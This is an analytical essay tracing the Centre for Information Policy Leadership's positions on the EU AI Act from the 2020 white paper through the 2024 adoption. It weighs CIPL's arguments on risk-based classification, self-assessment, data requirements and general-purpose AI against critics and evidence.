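# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership and the EU AI Act: submissions and positions, 2020 to 2026

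## CIPL and its first proposals for EU rules on AI, 2020 to March 2021

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data-policy think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, began sending the Commission its views on such a law in 2020. It has argued that the EU should regulate only high-risk uses of AI, set required outcomes but let companies choose the methods, and rely on risk assessments that companies carry out and document themselves.

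The law firm and a group of leading companies founded the centre in 2001, according to CIPL's *Who We Are*, and it works from Washington, Brussels and London. The firm and the member companies also fund it, and CIPL (2021) counted 80 member companies. CIPL generally writes its white papers and consultation responses with members' input. The footnote that discloses this also says that nothing in the paper represents the views of any individual member or of the firm. Even if the papers represent no single company's position, companies that would have to obey the law fund them and comment on them. On its current membership page, CIPL offers those who join "a direct pathway to influence global data policy". This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence behind them.

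CIPL came to AI from its work on data protection. It started its AI project in 2018 on the premise that AI strains privacy law, because organisations reuse data for purposes nobody foresaw, on systems that their own programmers do not always understand. It held an industry-only session in Brussels in October 2018 and a roundtable with the Commission on AI ethics guidelines in June 2019. CIPL therefore took the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as its model for an AI law, above all the GDPR's rule that organisations must assess and manage their own risks. Under the general principle, which CIPL calls organisational accountability, an organisation must adopt measures suited to its risks and be able to demonstrate them.

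### The white paper and CIPL's first response

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. It often starts with a white paper, which sets out options and invites comment, and then publishes a draft. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers each work out amendments. The three institutions then settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues.

The Commission's white paper on AI, published on 19 February 2020, proposed new obligations only for high-risk uses, which had to meet two criteria. First, the use had to fall in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list those sectors exhaustively, and the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. Second, the use itself had to be risky. A fault in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally endanger anyone, so the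 system would not count as high-risk despite being used in a risky sector. The Commission would treat some uses as high-risk in any sector: recruitment, other uses that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd by comparing them with a database.

High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. Before sale, they would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements that could cover their algorithms and data. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for other systems. The consultation had received more than 1,200 responses by 14 June, 29% of them from companies and business associations, according to *EU White Paper on AI*, an account by the law firm Stephens Scown.

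CIPL responded to the European Commission's AI White Paper on 11 June 2020. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Submits Response to EU Commission’s AI White Paper* (2020), CIPL's main proposal was that an impact assessment, rather than the sector, should determine whether the law applied to a proposed use of AI. This structured analysis would examine how the use might affect people, including its benefits and what CIPL calls "reticence risk", the harm or lost benefit that comes from not using a technology. Legislators could still name uses they considered high-risk, but only as rebuttable presumptions, which an organisation could overturn by showing that its own case did not fit.

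CIPL wanted to narrow the Commission's prior checks so that organisations would consult a regulator in advance only for the riskiest uses, where they could not mitigate the risk. It asked that new rules neither duplicate nor contradict the GDPR, and that data protection authorities keep their powers wherever AI processes personal data. It also asked that AI experts from several regulators form "regulatory hubs" for cases that cross borders or sectors.

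CIPL had prepared the point about duplication three months earlier, in a legal note written with its host firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth. According to the firm, the note covered the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and its requirement that organisations carry out a data protection impact assessment when they use new technologies in risky ways.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that advises the EU institutions on privacy, gave CIPL some support on both points, though it has no member companies to represent. In its opinion of 29 June 2020, the EDPS (2020) considered extra rules unnecessary for risks to people whose personal data an AI system processes, because the GDPR's risk-based duties already adapt to each application. It also wanted an impact assessment to decide what counts as high-risk, with the sector used only to presume that an assessment is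 needed.

The agreement ended there. The EDPS criticised the white paper's test as too narrow because it would leave people unprotected from harmful uses outside the listed sectors. CIPL worried more that rigid categories would catch harmless uses. The EDPS also pointed out that data protection law, including the GDPR, mainly protects individuals, which weakens the case against new rules. For example, if predictive policing slowly turns a neighbourhood into a heavily patrolled area, no specific person has suffered discrimination, and neither privacy law nor equality law covers the harm well.

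### The scheme of March 2021

CIPL published fuller proposals on 22 March 2021 in its *Recommendations on Adopting a Risk-Based Approach*. The Commission presented its draft Act thirty days later, so the proposals probably came too late to change it much. The paper is the clearest statement of what CIPL wanted before it had seen the draft, and CIPL restated many of its ideas in later papers.

CIPL proposed that a company with a new AI system begin by quickly screening it against criteria in the law and in official guidance. If the use obviously carried very little risk, the company could stop there. CIPL listed many uses that it thought belonged in this group, including spam filtering, machine translation, logistics, content moderation and detecting fraudulent transactions. It wanted the law to explicitly exclude such uses from its scope.

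Otherwise the company would carry out a full impact assessment, with five considerations:

1. how severe and how likely harm is, to individuals, groups or society;
2. how far people are meaningfully involved in the process and review the results;
3. how large and how likely the benefits are;
4. the reticence risk, judged against the way things work now without AI;
5. the measures available to mitigate the risks.

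The assessment would determine the classification. The law would set what CIPL called guardrails, such as categories of harm that every assessment must consider, including discrimination, identity theft and financial loss. An advisory "AI innovation board", with members from regulators, the Commission, industry and civil society, would publish and update criteria and examples of high-risk uses. The examples would again be rebuttable presumptions, but CIPL did not say who would judge a rebuttal. A company could take its case to the board but would not have to.

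CIPL gave the example of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. Suppose a clinic uses AI to sort retinal images so that urgent patients do not wait weeks for an ophthalmologist to review theirs. Under the Commission's test, the tool would probably be high-risk, because healthcare is a listed sector and a mistake could injure someone. Under CIPL's approach, the clinic could argue that the software only sets the order of the queue, that a doctor still makes the diagnosis, and that without the tool urgent patients would continue to wait weeks. CIPL concluded that such a use "may not necessarily" be high-risk. The same technology might well be high-risk if the clinic let it diagnose the disease and start treatment without further medical review.

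The example does show that a regulator can learn little about risk from a label such as "medical imaging". But it is also favourable to CIPL's argument. Triage software can harm patients by wrongly ranking them as low priority, so that they wait longest. Whether that risk is high depends on the error rate and the length of the queue, and the clinic or its supplier would make that judgment.

CIPL listed fraud detection among the low-risk uses, but in an appendix to the same paper it counted decisions on access to banking among those that affect a person as significantly as a legal decision. A system that scores the fraud risk of people who want to open a bank account fits both categories. This supports CIPL's general view that context matters, but it makes it harder to argue that a quick screening can settle whether a use is low-risk.

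CIPL's statements about benefits are also in tension. It listed benefits among the five considerations in an assessment whose stated purpose is to identify high-risk uses, but wrote a few paragraphs later that the benefit "should not directly affect the risk classification". Perhaps the assessment has two purposes, first to classify the system and then to help the company decide whether to go ahead, with benefits relevant only to the second. That would fit CIPL's explanation that a company should not drop a valuable project merely because it might be high-risk. But CIPL did not separate the two purposes in its list. The distinction matters because a dangerous but very useful system could escape the law altogether if benefits counted towards classification, whereas otherwise it would remain covered and the company would have to justify it.

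Mitigation raises a similar problem, and CIPL did not qualify its proposal on this point. The law would require human review for high-risk systems, but CIPL listed human review as a reason to find that a system is not high-risk. A company could therefore leave the law's scope by promising human review, and nothing in the new law would then require it to keep that promise.

### Duties and enforcement

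For systems that remained in scope, CIPL wanted outcome-based rules, which specify a result such as fairness, accuracy or transparency and let the organisation choose the method. It argued that detailed requirements would soon be out of date. It also opposed fixed numerical targets, because the desired outcomes can conflict with one another and change over time. CIPL argued that to prove a system is unbiased towards a group, a company needs data about who belongs to that group, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data when it concerns ethnicity, health or religion.

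CIPL's central proposal was a clause it drafted for the law. It would require organisations to take suitable technical and organisational measures, chosen in light of the context, purpose, impact, risks and benefits of their AI applications. The measures would have to reduce the risks appropriately while enabling compliance with the law's principles. Organisations would have to be able to prove that they had taken the measures, and to update them when necessary. The wording is close to Article 24 of the GDPR, with two differences that favour companies. CIPL added benefits to the factors that determine how much an organisation must do, and it required measures "enabling" compliance, whereas the GDPR requires measures to "ensure" it.

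A company would comply with the clause by running a management programme. CIPL's accountability framework, developed for privacy, has seven elements: leadership and oversight, risk assessment, policies and procedures, transparency, training, monitoring, and response to complaints and failures. Higher risks would require stronger measures under each element. CIPL argued that organisations are best placed to choose their own controls and check that they work. It also wanted regulators to reward good programmes, for example by counting them in a company's favour in public procurement or when setting a penalty.

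Under CIPL's proposal, a company would consult a regulator or undergo a conformity assessment before launch only if high risk remained after mitigation, as with facial recognition that identifies people in public places, or some uses of AI in policing. CIPL cited the GDPR as a precedent. In drafting it, legislators dropped the previous EU privacy law's general duty to notify authorities of data processing, because the duty produced paperwork without always improving protection. This is a fair point about notifications, but notifying an authority is a much weaker safeguard than testing whether a product works.

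Under CIPL's proposals, existing regulators would supervise AI together with an EU-level hub of experts, instead of a new agency. They would start with guidance and dialogue, tolerate honest error, and run regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a company tests an innovation with a regulator. Fines would be a last resort, for the most serious or repeated infringements or for those that cause real and lasting harm. CIPL was therefore proposing to relax both the checks before launch and the penalties afterwards. Its comparison with the GDPR is weakest here, since that law dropped prior notification but introduced fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

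### The Open Loop evidence

All this depends on whether companies can assess their own risks competently. CIPL's one piece of evidence that they can was the Open Loop project, in which ten European AI start-ups tried out impact assessments. CIPL reported that all of them became better at identifying and mitigating risks, and that the exercise sped up delivery to market and lowered costs. CIPL did not state in the text who ran the project, but a footnote linked to Facebook's announcement of it.

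Facebook had initiated the programme, which tested Facebook's own idea. Andrade and Kontschieder (2021) explained in *AI Impact Assessment* that the company had responded to the white paper by proposing a self-run impact assessment as a more flexible alternative to the Commission's conformity assessments. Organisations would consult a regulator beforehand only if high risks remained that they could not reasonably mitigate. CIPL had proposed nearly the same thing, though neither necessarily copied the other, since the GDPR already contains such a rule. The two were in contact, however, as the report's acknowledgements thank CIPL's president, Bojana Bellamy, and its director of privacy policy, Nathalie Laneret, among the experts who attended the workshops.

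The test ran for four weeks in autumn 2020. Each company picked one of its AI applications and simulated an assessment, at first with only a short mock law as a guide and later with a "playbook" of harms, values and possible safeguards. The organisers collected reactions through surveys on a smartphone app. Two of the ten companies took part only in the first week. Andrade and Kontschieder acknowledged that the group was too small to yield representative figures. The organisers had also promised not to judge anybody's product, so the exercise could show that companies found the process useful, but hardly that their conclusions were right. A four-week simulation also could not measure time to market.

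The detailed findings are less encouraging than CIPL's summary. Only half of the participants felt confident that they could comply from the legal text alone. Most focused more on faults in the system itself, such as biased data or poor performance, than on its wider effects on fairness, autonomy or well-being. All said that they would change their assessments after reading the playbook, which supports CIPL's call for practical guidance but also suggests that the first attempts had missed things. Andrade and Kontschieder also found gaps in two of the four steps, judging how severe a risk is and judging what risk remains after mitigation. CIPL's scheme relies on both, because severity helps to decide whether the law applies and the remaining risk decides whether a regulator hears of the system before launch. Clearer guidance might close the gaps, as they hoped, but on this evidence CIPL was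 too quick to call the method effective for identifying high-risk AI.

### The objection from rights

The digital rights organisation Access Now rejected the premise that companies should do this weighing at all. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, written a few months before the draft Act, it criticised the Commission's plans, but its criticism applies with more force to CIPL's version, which left more to the companies. Access Now argued that fundamental rights should not be balanced against a company's interests, because people hold them whether a risk is high or low. It also argued that a company that wants to sell a product has an interest in finding that the product's risks are small.

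CIPL's texts contain a decent answer on the principle. CIPL compared its weighing of benefits and risks to the "legitimate interests" test in the GDPR, which allows an organisation to process personal data for its own purposes unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. Under European law, companies thus already have to weigh their interests against rights in some situations. Access Now had already argued that such provisions are a small part of a law built on rights. It quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who stated in 2014 that people's rights hold regardless of the level of risk. CIPL could accept this for the GDPR because it proposed to scale the measures companies take, not people's rights.

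CIPL cited the GDPR as its model, but its proposal to leave low-risk AI out of the new law entirely does not fit easily with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, every organisation that processes personal data has some basic duties, and further duties apply as the risk rises. The white paper, whose structure CIPL kept, was "all or nothing", with new duties for high-risk uses and none for the rest. The EDPS drew attention to this difference.

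CIPL's answer on incentives is weaker. It could point to the harms that the law would require companies to consider, the seats for civil society on the innovation board, and the duty to demonstrate that measures are in place. But that duty would apply only to systems already in scope. A company that wrongly decided its product was out of scope would not have to explain the decision to anyone under the new law, and CIPL proposed no register or outside check that would reveal the mistake. Access Now gave an example of a system that might be missed, software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Many people consider it trivial, but it systematically misclassifies transgender people. A quick screening by the company that makes the software seems unlikely to catch the problem.

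Access Now wanted an impact assessment for every AI application, in both the public and private sectors. Whoever wanted to build or use the system would bear the burden of proof, and independent experts and regulators would be involved before launch and at intervals afterwards. This would address the worry about incentives, but it would also require reviews of many low-risk systems, such as spam filters. Access Now also wanted to ban some uses, chiefly remote biometric identification, because it believed no safeguard could make them compatible with fundamental rights. The EDPS supported a moratorium on automated recognition of people in public spaces, while CIPL would have let organisations take such systems to a regulator for prior consultation.

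## CIPL's response to the draft AI Act, July 2021

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the draft of 21 April, kept the white paper's focus on high-risk uses but replaced its risky sectors with a list of specific uses. It would ban subliminal manipulation likely to harm people, the harmful exploitation of people vulnerable through age or disability, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. An AI system would count as high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as a lift, or if its use appeared in Annex III, which covered eight areas including employment, education and policing. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, would have to manage its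 risks, control the quality of its data, document it and make human oversight possible. For most Annex III systems, the provider would check its own compliance and then register the system in a public database. Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes would be subject to transparency rules, and other AI could follow voluntary codes. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to *The EU’s New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

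CIPL (2021) responded on 29 July. It welcomed the decision to regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology or entire sectors. It also welcomed self-assessment, reliance on common European technical standards, and a legal basis for regulatory sandboxes. CIPL wrote that the draft incorporated several recommendations from its March paper, and its host firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth (2021), also listed the creation of an AI innovation board.

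The similarity between the draft and CIPL's proposals does not show that CIPL influenced it. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission had compared its options in an impact assessment, whose preferred option was binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for the rest. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the revised assessment on 21 March 2021, the day before CIPL published its recommendations. CIPL's submission of June 2020 came early enough to influence the draft, but many others who responded to the white paper wanted the same things. Most respondents favoured a risk-based approach. More than half of those with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess their own risks beforehand and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards.

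The draft only loosely matched some of CIPL's earlier proposals. CIPL had wanted industry and civil society to sit on the board, but the draft gave the seats to the member states and the Commission. In July, CIPL complained that industry had no permanent role. The draft also gave self-assessment a different purpose. In March, CIPL had wanted a company's own assessment to decide whether a system was high-risk. Under the draft, the law would classify the system and the company would check that it met the requirements. CIPL's July response asked for a narrower high-risk list and for duties that companies could calibrate to their own risk assessments. It did not repeat the earlier request for rebuttable presumptions.

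### What the law should cover

The draft Act defined AI as software that uses any technique listed in an annex and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people set. CIPL objected that this would cover much modern software that is not truly AI. It wanted to limit the term to systems that learn by themselves, adapt over time and make decisions similar to human cognitive acts, such as driving a car or judging a job application. It also wanted the law to expressly exclude processes that humans define, because it thought the GDPR and other laws were sufficient to govern them in most circumstances.

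A broad definition would have put little burden on most software companies, because the heavy duties applied only to high-risk uses. But CIPL's version would have exempted some systems the law was meant to cover. A recruiter's handwritten scoring formula, for example, can reject applicants as unfairly as a trained model can. Read literally, the test would even exclude a model that a company trains once and then leaves unchanged, because such a model does not adapt over time. The test is also hard to reconcile with CIPL's principle that the law should regulate uses and not technology.

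CIPL also found the wording of the ban on manipulation too open-ended. It feared that undefined terms such as "subliminal techniques" could cover ordinary advertising, and that companies would abandon beneficial uses rather than risk the penalties. The request for definitions was fair, but the ban covered only practices that caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm, which would exclude most advertising.

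CIPL cited task allocation as its example of an overly broad entry in Annex III. The draft put software that assigns work in the same category as software that selects job applicants, and CIPL argued that common task allocation does not create the same level of risk. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the Commission said that such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects and livelihoods, including those of people who work through online platforms (text at EU Monitor). The entry covers very different cases. Software that passes support requests to whichever employee is free hardly threatens anyone's livelihood, but if an app pays a courier per delivery, task allocation determines the courier's income. CIPL wanted a narrower list but offered no wording to distinguish these cases.

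The draft would also let the Commission add uses to Annex III within the eight areas. The Commission would have to consider whether a use had already caused harm or significant concern, as shown by reports and documented allegations submitted to national authorities. CIPL wanted to replace these reports and allegations with final decisions by a court or administrative body, reached after the company had been able to present a full defence. That standard is suitable for punishing a company, but adding a use to Annex III is not a punishment. If the Commission had to wait for final decisions, people could suffer the harm for years before the rules applied. CIPL also suggested that the GDPR's right to erasure might allow people to reverse an AI system's outcome, but deleting the data would not give a rejected applicant the job.

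CIPL warned that nearly all AI in consumer devices would become high-risk. The EU's radio equipment law was one of the product laws that could trigger this classification, and many devices contain Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. CIPL asked for a clear distinction between AI that is integral to the radio equipment and AI that merely shares a device with it. The warning seems exaggerated. Under these product laws, the draft treated AI as high-risk only if it was a safety component or itself a regulated product, and only if the product required a check by an outside body. A speaker's music recommendations would not qualify. CIPL's request for a better explanation of "safety component", including whether it covered cybersecurity systems, was better justified.

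CIPL also wanted the law to distinguish biometric identification from authentication. Identification compares one person's data with many records to find out who they are, whereas authentication compares two samples to confirm that they belong to the same person. CIPL was worried about uses such as unlocking a phone with a fingerprint or proving identity to open a bank account online. The draft already made part of this distinction by defining remote biometric identification as identifying people at a distance, by comparison with a database, without knowing beforehand whether they would be present.

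An explicit sentence on authentication would still have been useful, but CIPL went further and asked that the Act not cover authentication at all. In the same part of the response, it conceded that the risks of identity verification would be high if a failure had a significant negative impact or the person had no fallback. Someone who cannot claim a welfare benefit because the software fails to match their face may be in that position.

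### Data, incidents and supervision

Overall, CIPL considered the high-risk requirements too prescriptive. It repeated its call for outcome-based rules and again cited the Open Loop trial in support. The European Commission believed it had already left providers free to choose their methods, since they could follow technical standards or develop their own solutions.

CIPL objected to the European Commission's proposed requirement that training, validation and testing data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". It replied that human labellers make mistakes and that even experts disagree about ambiguous cases. It also argued that no data set is complete, that collecting more personal data to fill the gaps creates privacy risks, and that some providers work only with their clients' data. CIPL wanted the requirement removed or softened to best efforts or industry standards.

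The Commission's recitals contained a milder version of the requirement, that data be "sufficiently" free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The simplest remedy was to move that qualification into the binding article. Removing the requirement would have gone too far. CIPL argued that good AI systems remain accurate despite errors in their data, which is plausible when the errors are scattered. But if past assessors consistently underrated one group of people, a model trained on their ratings will probably learn to do the same. CIPL recognised the wider problem of bias and asked for the Act to allow the use of sensitive data to measure and reduce it in all AI systems, not just high-risk ones.

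The draft required providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, as well as malfunctions that breached their obligations under EU law. It defined a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. CIPL contradicted itself on this definition. In its section on definitions, it called the definition too broad and wanted to align it with product liability, where a defect must be the legal cause of the harm. In its section on reporting, it called the same definition "sufficiently limited in scope" and objected only to the term "malfunctioning", which it wanted to limit to serious cases.

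The second position is easier to defend because incident reports help authorities prevent further harm, whereas product liability law determines who pays for it. Near misses are therefore worth reporting even though nobody owes compensation for them. However, CIPL overstated its objection to "malfunctioning". It feared that providers would have to report whenever a system did not perform as intended, but the duty applied only if the malfunction also breached EU law. CIPL's point about duplication was stronger, since one incident could require separate reports under the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's network security rules, to different regulators and with different deadlines. CIPL asked the Commission to specify which duty applied when.

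CIPL had similar concerns about the draft's overlap with the GDPR in general. It wanted companies to be able to reuse their data protection impact assessments for risk management under the AI Act. This would save work when one company both develops and uses a system. But the customer often carries out the GDPR assessment for its own use, while the draft made the provider responsible for risk management.

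CIPL also asked whether providers could lawfully use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect bias. The draft allowed this for high-risk systems where strictly necessary, and CIPL asked whether the GDPR's restrictions would change to match. The draft's recitals, available at EU Monitor, were confusing on this point. The Commission wrote in one that the Act should not be understood as a legal ground for processing personal data, including sensitive data. Three recitals later, it wrote that providers should be able to process sensitive data to correct bias, as a matter of substantial public interest.

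The draft let each member state choose its supervisory authorities, with one of them as the national supervisor. CIPL thought this was complex and might lead to inconsistent decisions across borders. It proposed a single point of contact for each AI system. This would be the data protection authority if the system processes personal data or affects people's rights. In other cases, such as manufacturing, the authority with the most relevant expertise could lead. CIPL also wanted existing sectoral authorities to keep their supervision, which can conflict with this proposal. For example, the Commission planned to put financial supervisors in charge of AI in banks, but a bank's credit scoring system processes personal data, so under CIPL's rule the data protection authority would lead.

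### General-purpose AI and open source

CIPL saw early that the draft left a gap for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can perform many tasks and be built into many other products. The draft classified systems as high-risk based on the provider's intended purpose, but the developer of a general text model may have no particular purpose in mind. If a customer used the model to screen job applicants, the draft did not make clear what obligations the developer had. The recitals said only that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with providers and users "as appropriate".

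For GPAI systems, CIPL argued that the deployer, which the draft called the "user", should bear the primary responsibility for compliance, while the provider could supply the information the deployer needs. It reasoned that the provider cannot know in advance whether a customer's use will be high-risk and cannot control exactly how the customer uses the system. The deployer controls the use, and only the deployer knows whether it has fed additional data into the system and can verify the end use. CIPL added that nobody should be responsible for something over which they have no control and little or no visibility.

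CIPL argued that developers of open-source AI, which others can use and modify, might stop sharing their tools if they had to comply with the Act. A city might use a public traffic-routing model to dispatch ambulances, or police might use an open tool for detecting deepfakes, although the developers never intended such high-risk uses. CIPL wanted the obligations to fall on whoever controls the system's purpose and use. It also claimed that the draft would apply to anyone who contributed code. That is doubtful, because the draft defined a provider as someone who develops a system, or has one developed, with a view to marketing it or putting it into service under their own name. But the definition included systems offered free of charge, so an organisation that released a complete system had reason to worry that it would be covered.

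The factual premises about use are broadly right, but they are weaker for a provider that runs the model on its own servers, because it can set conditions for customers and may see some of what they do. Any provider can also foresee some common uses, even if it cannot predict what a particular customer will do.

The argument fails where the defect lies in the model. Suppose a small company uses a general text model to rank job applications, and the model gives slightly lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names because of patterns in its training data. The company sees a few dozen rankings per vacancy, too few to reveal a small bias, and cannot inspect the training data. Even if it noticed the problem, it could not retrain the model and would have to work around the fault or stop using the product. The provider could test the model on thousands of applications that differ only in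 the name, then correct it for all its customers. If responsibility follows control, as CIPL's own principle implies, the provider should answer for this defect.

Giving the deployer information would not solve the problem, because a provider can pass on only what it knows, and without a duty to test for bias it may never learn that its system is biased. Some of the draft's requirements, including those on training data, also concern work that the provider finishes before the deployer sees the system. CIPL's premises better support dividing the duties, with the provider responsible for the model's data, testing and documentation, and the deployer for the purpose, any data it adds and oversight in use. CIPL came close to this elsewhere in the response, writing that not every organisation in the AI value chain can or should shoulder the same obligations.

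### The dispute over self-assessment

Under the draft, providers would assess their own compliance in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, an outside body had to assess the system unless the provider had fully applied the relevant European standards or, where applicable, the Commission's specifications. CIPL supported this arrangement. It argued that requiring prior approval for every high-risk system would harm innovation, that expertise in auditing AI was still scarce, as the Commission acknowledged, and that many companies could adapt the self-assessment processes they already had under the GDPR.

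Smuha and Yeung rejected this model in *The European Union's AI Act*. Both had worked with the Commission's expert group on AI, Yeung as a member and Smuha as its coordinator. They wrote about the final Act but argued that its enforcement flaws were already in the April 2021 draft. They called the approach "meta-regulation", in which the law requires companies to set up internal control systems but leaves them considerable discretion over what those contain. A provider judges whether the risk remaining after its safeguards is "acceptable", although the people exposed to that risk might judge it very differently. If a provider falsely declares that it complies, nobody may notice until an authority has reason to suspect a problem and investigates.

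As evidence, Smuha and Yeung cited a study of toy safety by Larson and Jordan. Toy manufacturers can certify their own products in the EU, while the United States requires independent verification. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. However, recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because they also depend on how actively authorities look for dangerous products. Smuha and Yeung also cited earlier studies that found higher rates of worker injury under self-assessment than under independent evaluation.

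Smuha and Yeung did not think that outside certification was enough either. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German certification body had approved the implants, but under the procedure PIP had chosen, it audited the company's quality management and did not have to inspect the implants. Smuha and Yeung wanted independent scrutiny of the product as well as the paperwork, which would require even more of the expertise that CIPL considered scarce.

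The shortage was a good reason not to require outside checks for every system in 2021. But it was temporary, and the Commission proposed in the recitals to limit outside checks "at least in an initial phase". CIPL did not suggest when or under what conditions to expand them.

CIPL's appeal to GDPR experience is more doubtful. According to the Commission, the expert group piloted a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI with more than 350 organisations. Smuha and Yeung recalled that most respondents were mystified by the requirement to consider how their AI affected fundamental rights. This is a recollection, not a published measurement, but it suggests that experience with privacy assessments did not prepare many companies for the broader task.

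The Commission's case for self-assessment also relied on strong enforcement once systems were on the market. Yet it estimated in the memorandum that a member state might need only 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision. CIPL's other requests, for narrower incident reporting and more protection for source code, would have given those staff less information. CIPL worried that reports of minor malfunctions would overload the authorities, but it argued that companies should therefore report less and did not ask for more staff.

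## CIPL during the final negotiations, and what the 2024 Act adopted

CIPL pointed out in July 2021 that the draft Act had a gap for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Few people outside the field had heard of such systems at the time, as Lee and Chaudhry recalled in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. By December 2023, GPAI was among the last topics the negotiators had to settle, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2023).

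Much of this change was due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which reportedly soon had 100 million users. But the Council had started drafting rules for GPAI before then, and it adopted its position on 6 December, days after the release. Parliament had more time to react. It adopted 771 amendments on 14 June 2023, according to Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act* (2023). One of them, Article 28b, covered "foundation models", the large general models on which other companies build products. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, and document and register the model, whatever their customers used it for. The trilogues began that month and produced an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

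CIPL seems to have published nothing addressed to the trilogue negotiators. The list of its AI papers in a later consultation response (CIPL, 2024) includes no such submission. CIPL may have made its case in private meetings, but the public record for this period consists of an opinion article by a CIPL director and a paper for governments worldwide.

### Gerlach's article

Natascha Gerlach, CIPL's director of privacy and data policy, wrote *The case of the EU AI Act* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She cited a December 2022 survey and said Parliament was still debating the bill, so the article probably appeared in the first half of 2023, before the trilogues.

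Gerlach praised the Commission's original proposal as risk-based and "relatively light-touch". CIPL's own 2021 response had been more critical, calling the high-risk requirements too prescriptive. She criticised the changes the Council and Parliament had since made, above all the "ever-expanding list" of high-risk uses in Annex III. She argued that fixed categories include harmless uses and miss dangerous ones that nobody thought to list. She wanted case-by-case risk assessments instead, combined with organisational accountability.

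Her complaint left out that the Council and Parliament, while adding uses to the list, had both also proposed filters that would remove some listed systems from high-risk status. If the danger is that the list misses harmful uses, one remedy is to make it easier to extend.

Gerlach's figures came from Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which the German initiative appliedAI published with start-up centres and national AI associations. She reported that 33–50% of the start-ups thought their technology might count as high-risk, which she called a "significant jump" from the 5–15% that the Commission had assumed.

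The survey covered 113 start-ups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in October and November 2022. About 33% expected their flagship product to be high-risk. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that another 15% were unsure, which probably explains the upper end of the range.

Liebl and Klein acknowledged that they did not know how well the respondents understood the Act, and 35% of respondents had not familiarised themselves with it before the survey. The questionnaire linked to the legal criteria, but its summary described high-risk AI as covering "certain areas of usage, including education, employment". The draft Act covered only specific uses within those areas, so a company that makes a vocabulary trainer could easily have classified it as high-risk by mistake.

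The two percentages also measure different things. The Commission estimated a share of all AI applications, whereas the start-ups in the survey each answered about one product. Many applications are routine tools, such as spam filters, that few founders would build a company around. Nobody asked these start-ups the same question about the 2021 draft, so the survey cannot show that the amendments caused an increase.

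Later work by appliedAI and its sister institute produced lower figures, but they were still too high to support the Commission's estimate for start-ups. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% of the AI systems in its sample as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, completed in 2026, applied the adopted Act to 628 German AI start-ups, using a language model and legal reviewers. Of the 559 that it could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The institute counted only the riskiest of each start-up's roughly four uses, so the share of uses that are high-risk is presumably smaller. Gerlach was probably right that start-ups were more exposed than the Commission's figure suggested, but the survey was weak evidence of how much more.

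On GPAI, Gerlach repeated CIPL's view that regulation should depend on how a model is used. A single model trained on health data might match patients to clinical trials, answer their questions or summarise their records for doctors, and the risk differs in each case. She thought customers should assess the risks of their own uses, while developers should document their models' intended uses and limits. She assumed developers would test their models thoroughly before release but did not propose a legal duty to do so.

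### The Ten Recommendations

CIPL released its second text, *Ten Recommendations for Global AI Regulation* (2023), on 29 September, during the trilogues. The timing was good because the negotiators had not yet agreed how to classify systems as high-risk. In an October note, the Council of the European Union (2023) described the talks on this as "inconclusive". However, CIPL's paper addressed all governments and mentioned the EU bill only in passing. CIPL later found that the G7's principles for advanced AI and a US executive order both largely agreed with its recommendations.

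In the paper, CIPL revived an idea it had left out of its response to the draft Act. It said that legislators should provide "at most, an illustrative list" of higher-risk and lower-risk uses, and that an organisation could rebut a classification in its own case. As in March 2021, CIPL did not say who would judge the rebuttal.

CIPL illustrated the point with k-nearest neighbours, a simple algorithm that makes a prediction about a new case from the most similar past cases. A shop can use it to recommend clothes, and a hospital can use it to predict a patient's risk of a heart attack. The patient may die if the prediction is wrong, whereas the shop only loses a sale if the recommendation is bad. The EU bill would already have treated the two systems differently, because Annex III lists uses. CIPL's example is a good argument against regulating algorithms, which the bill did not do.

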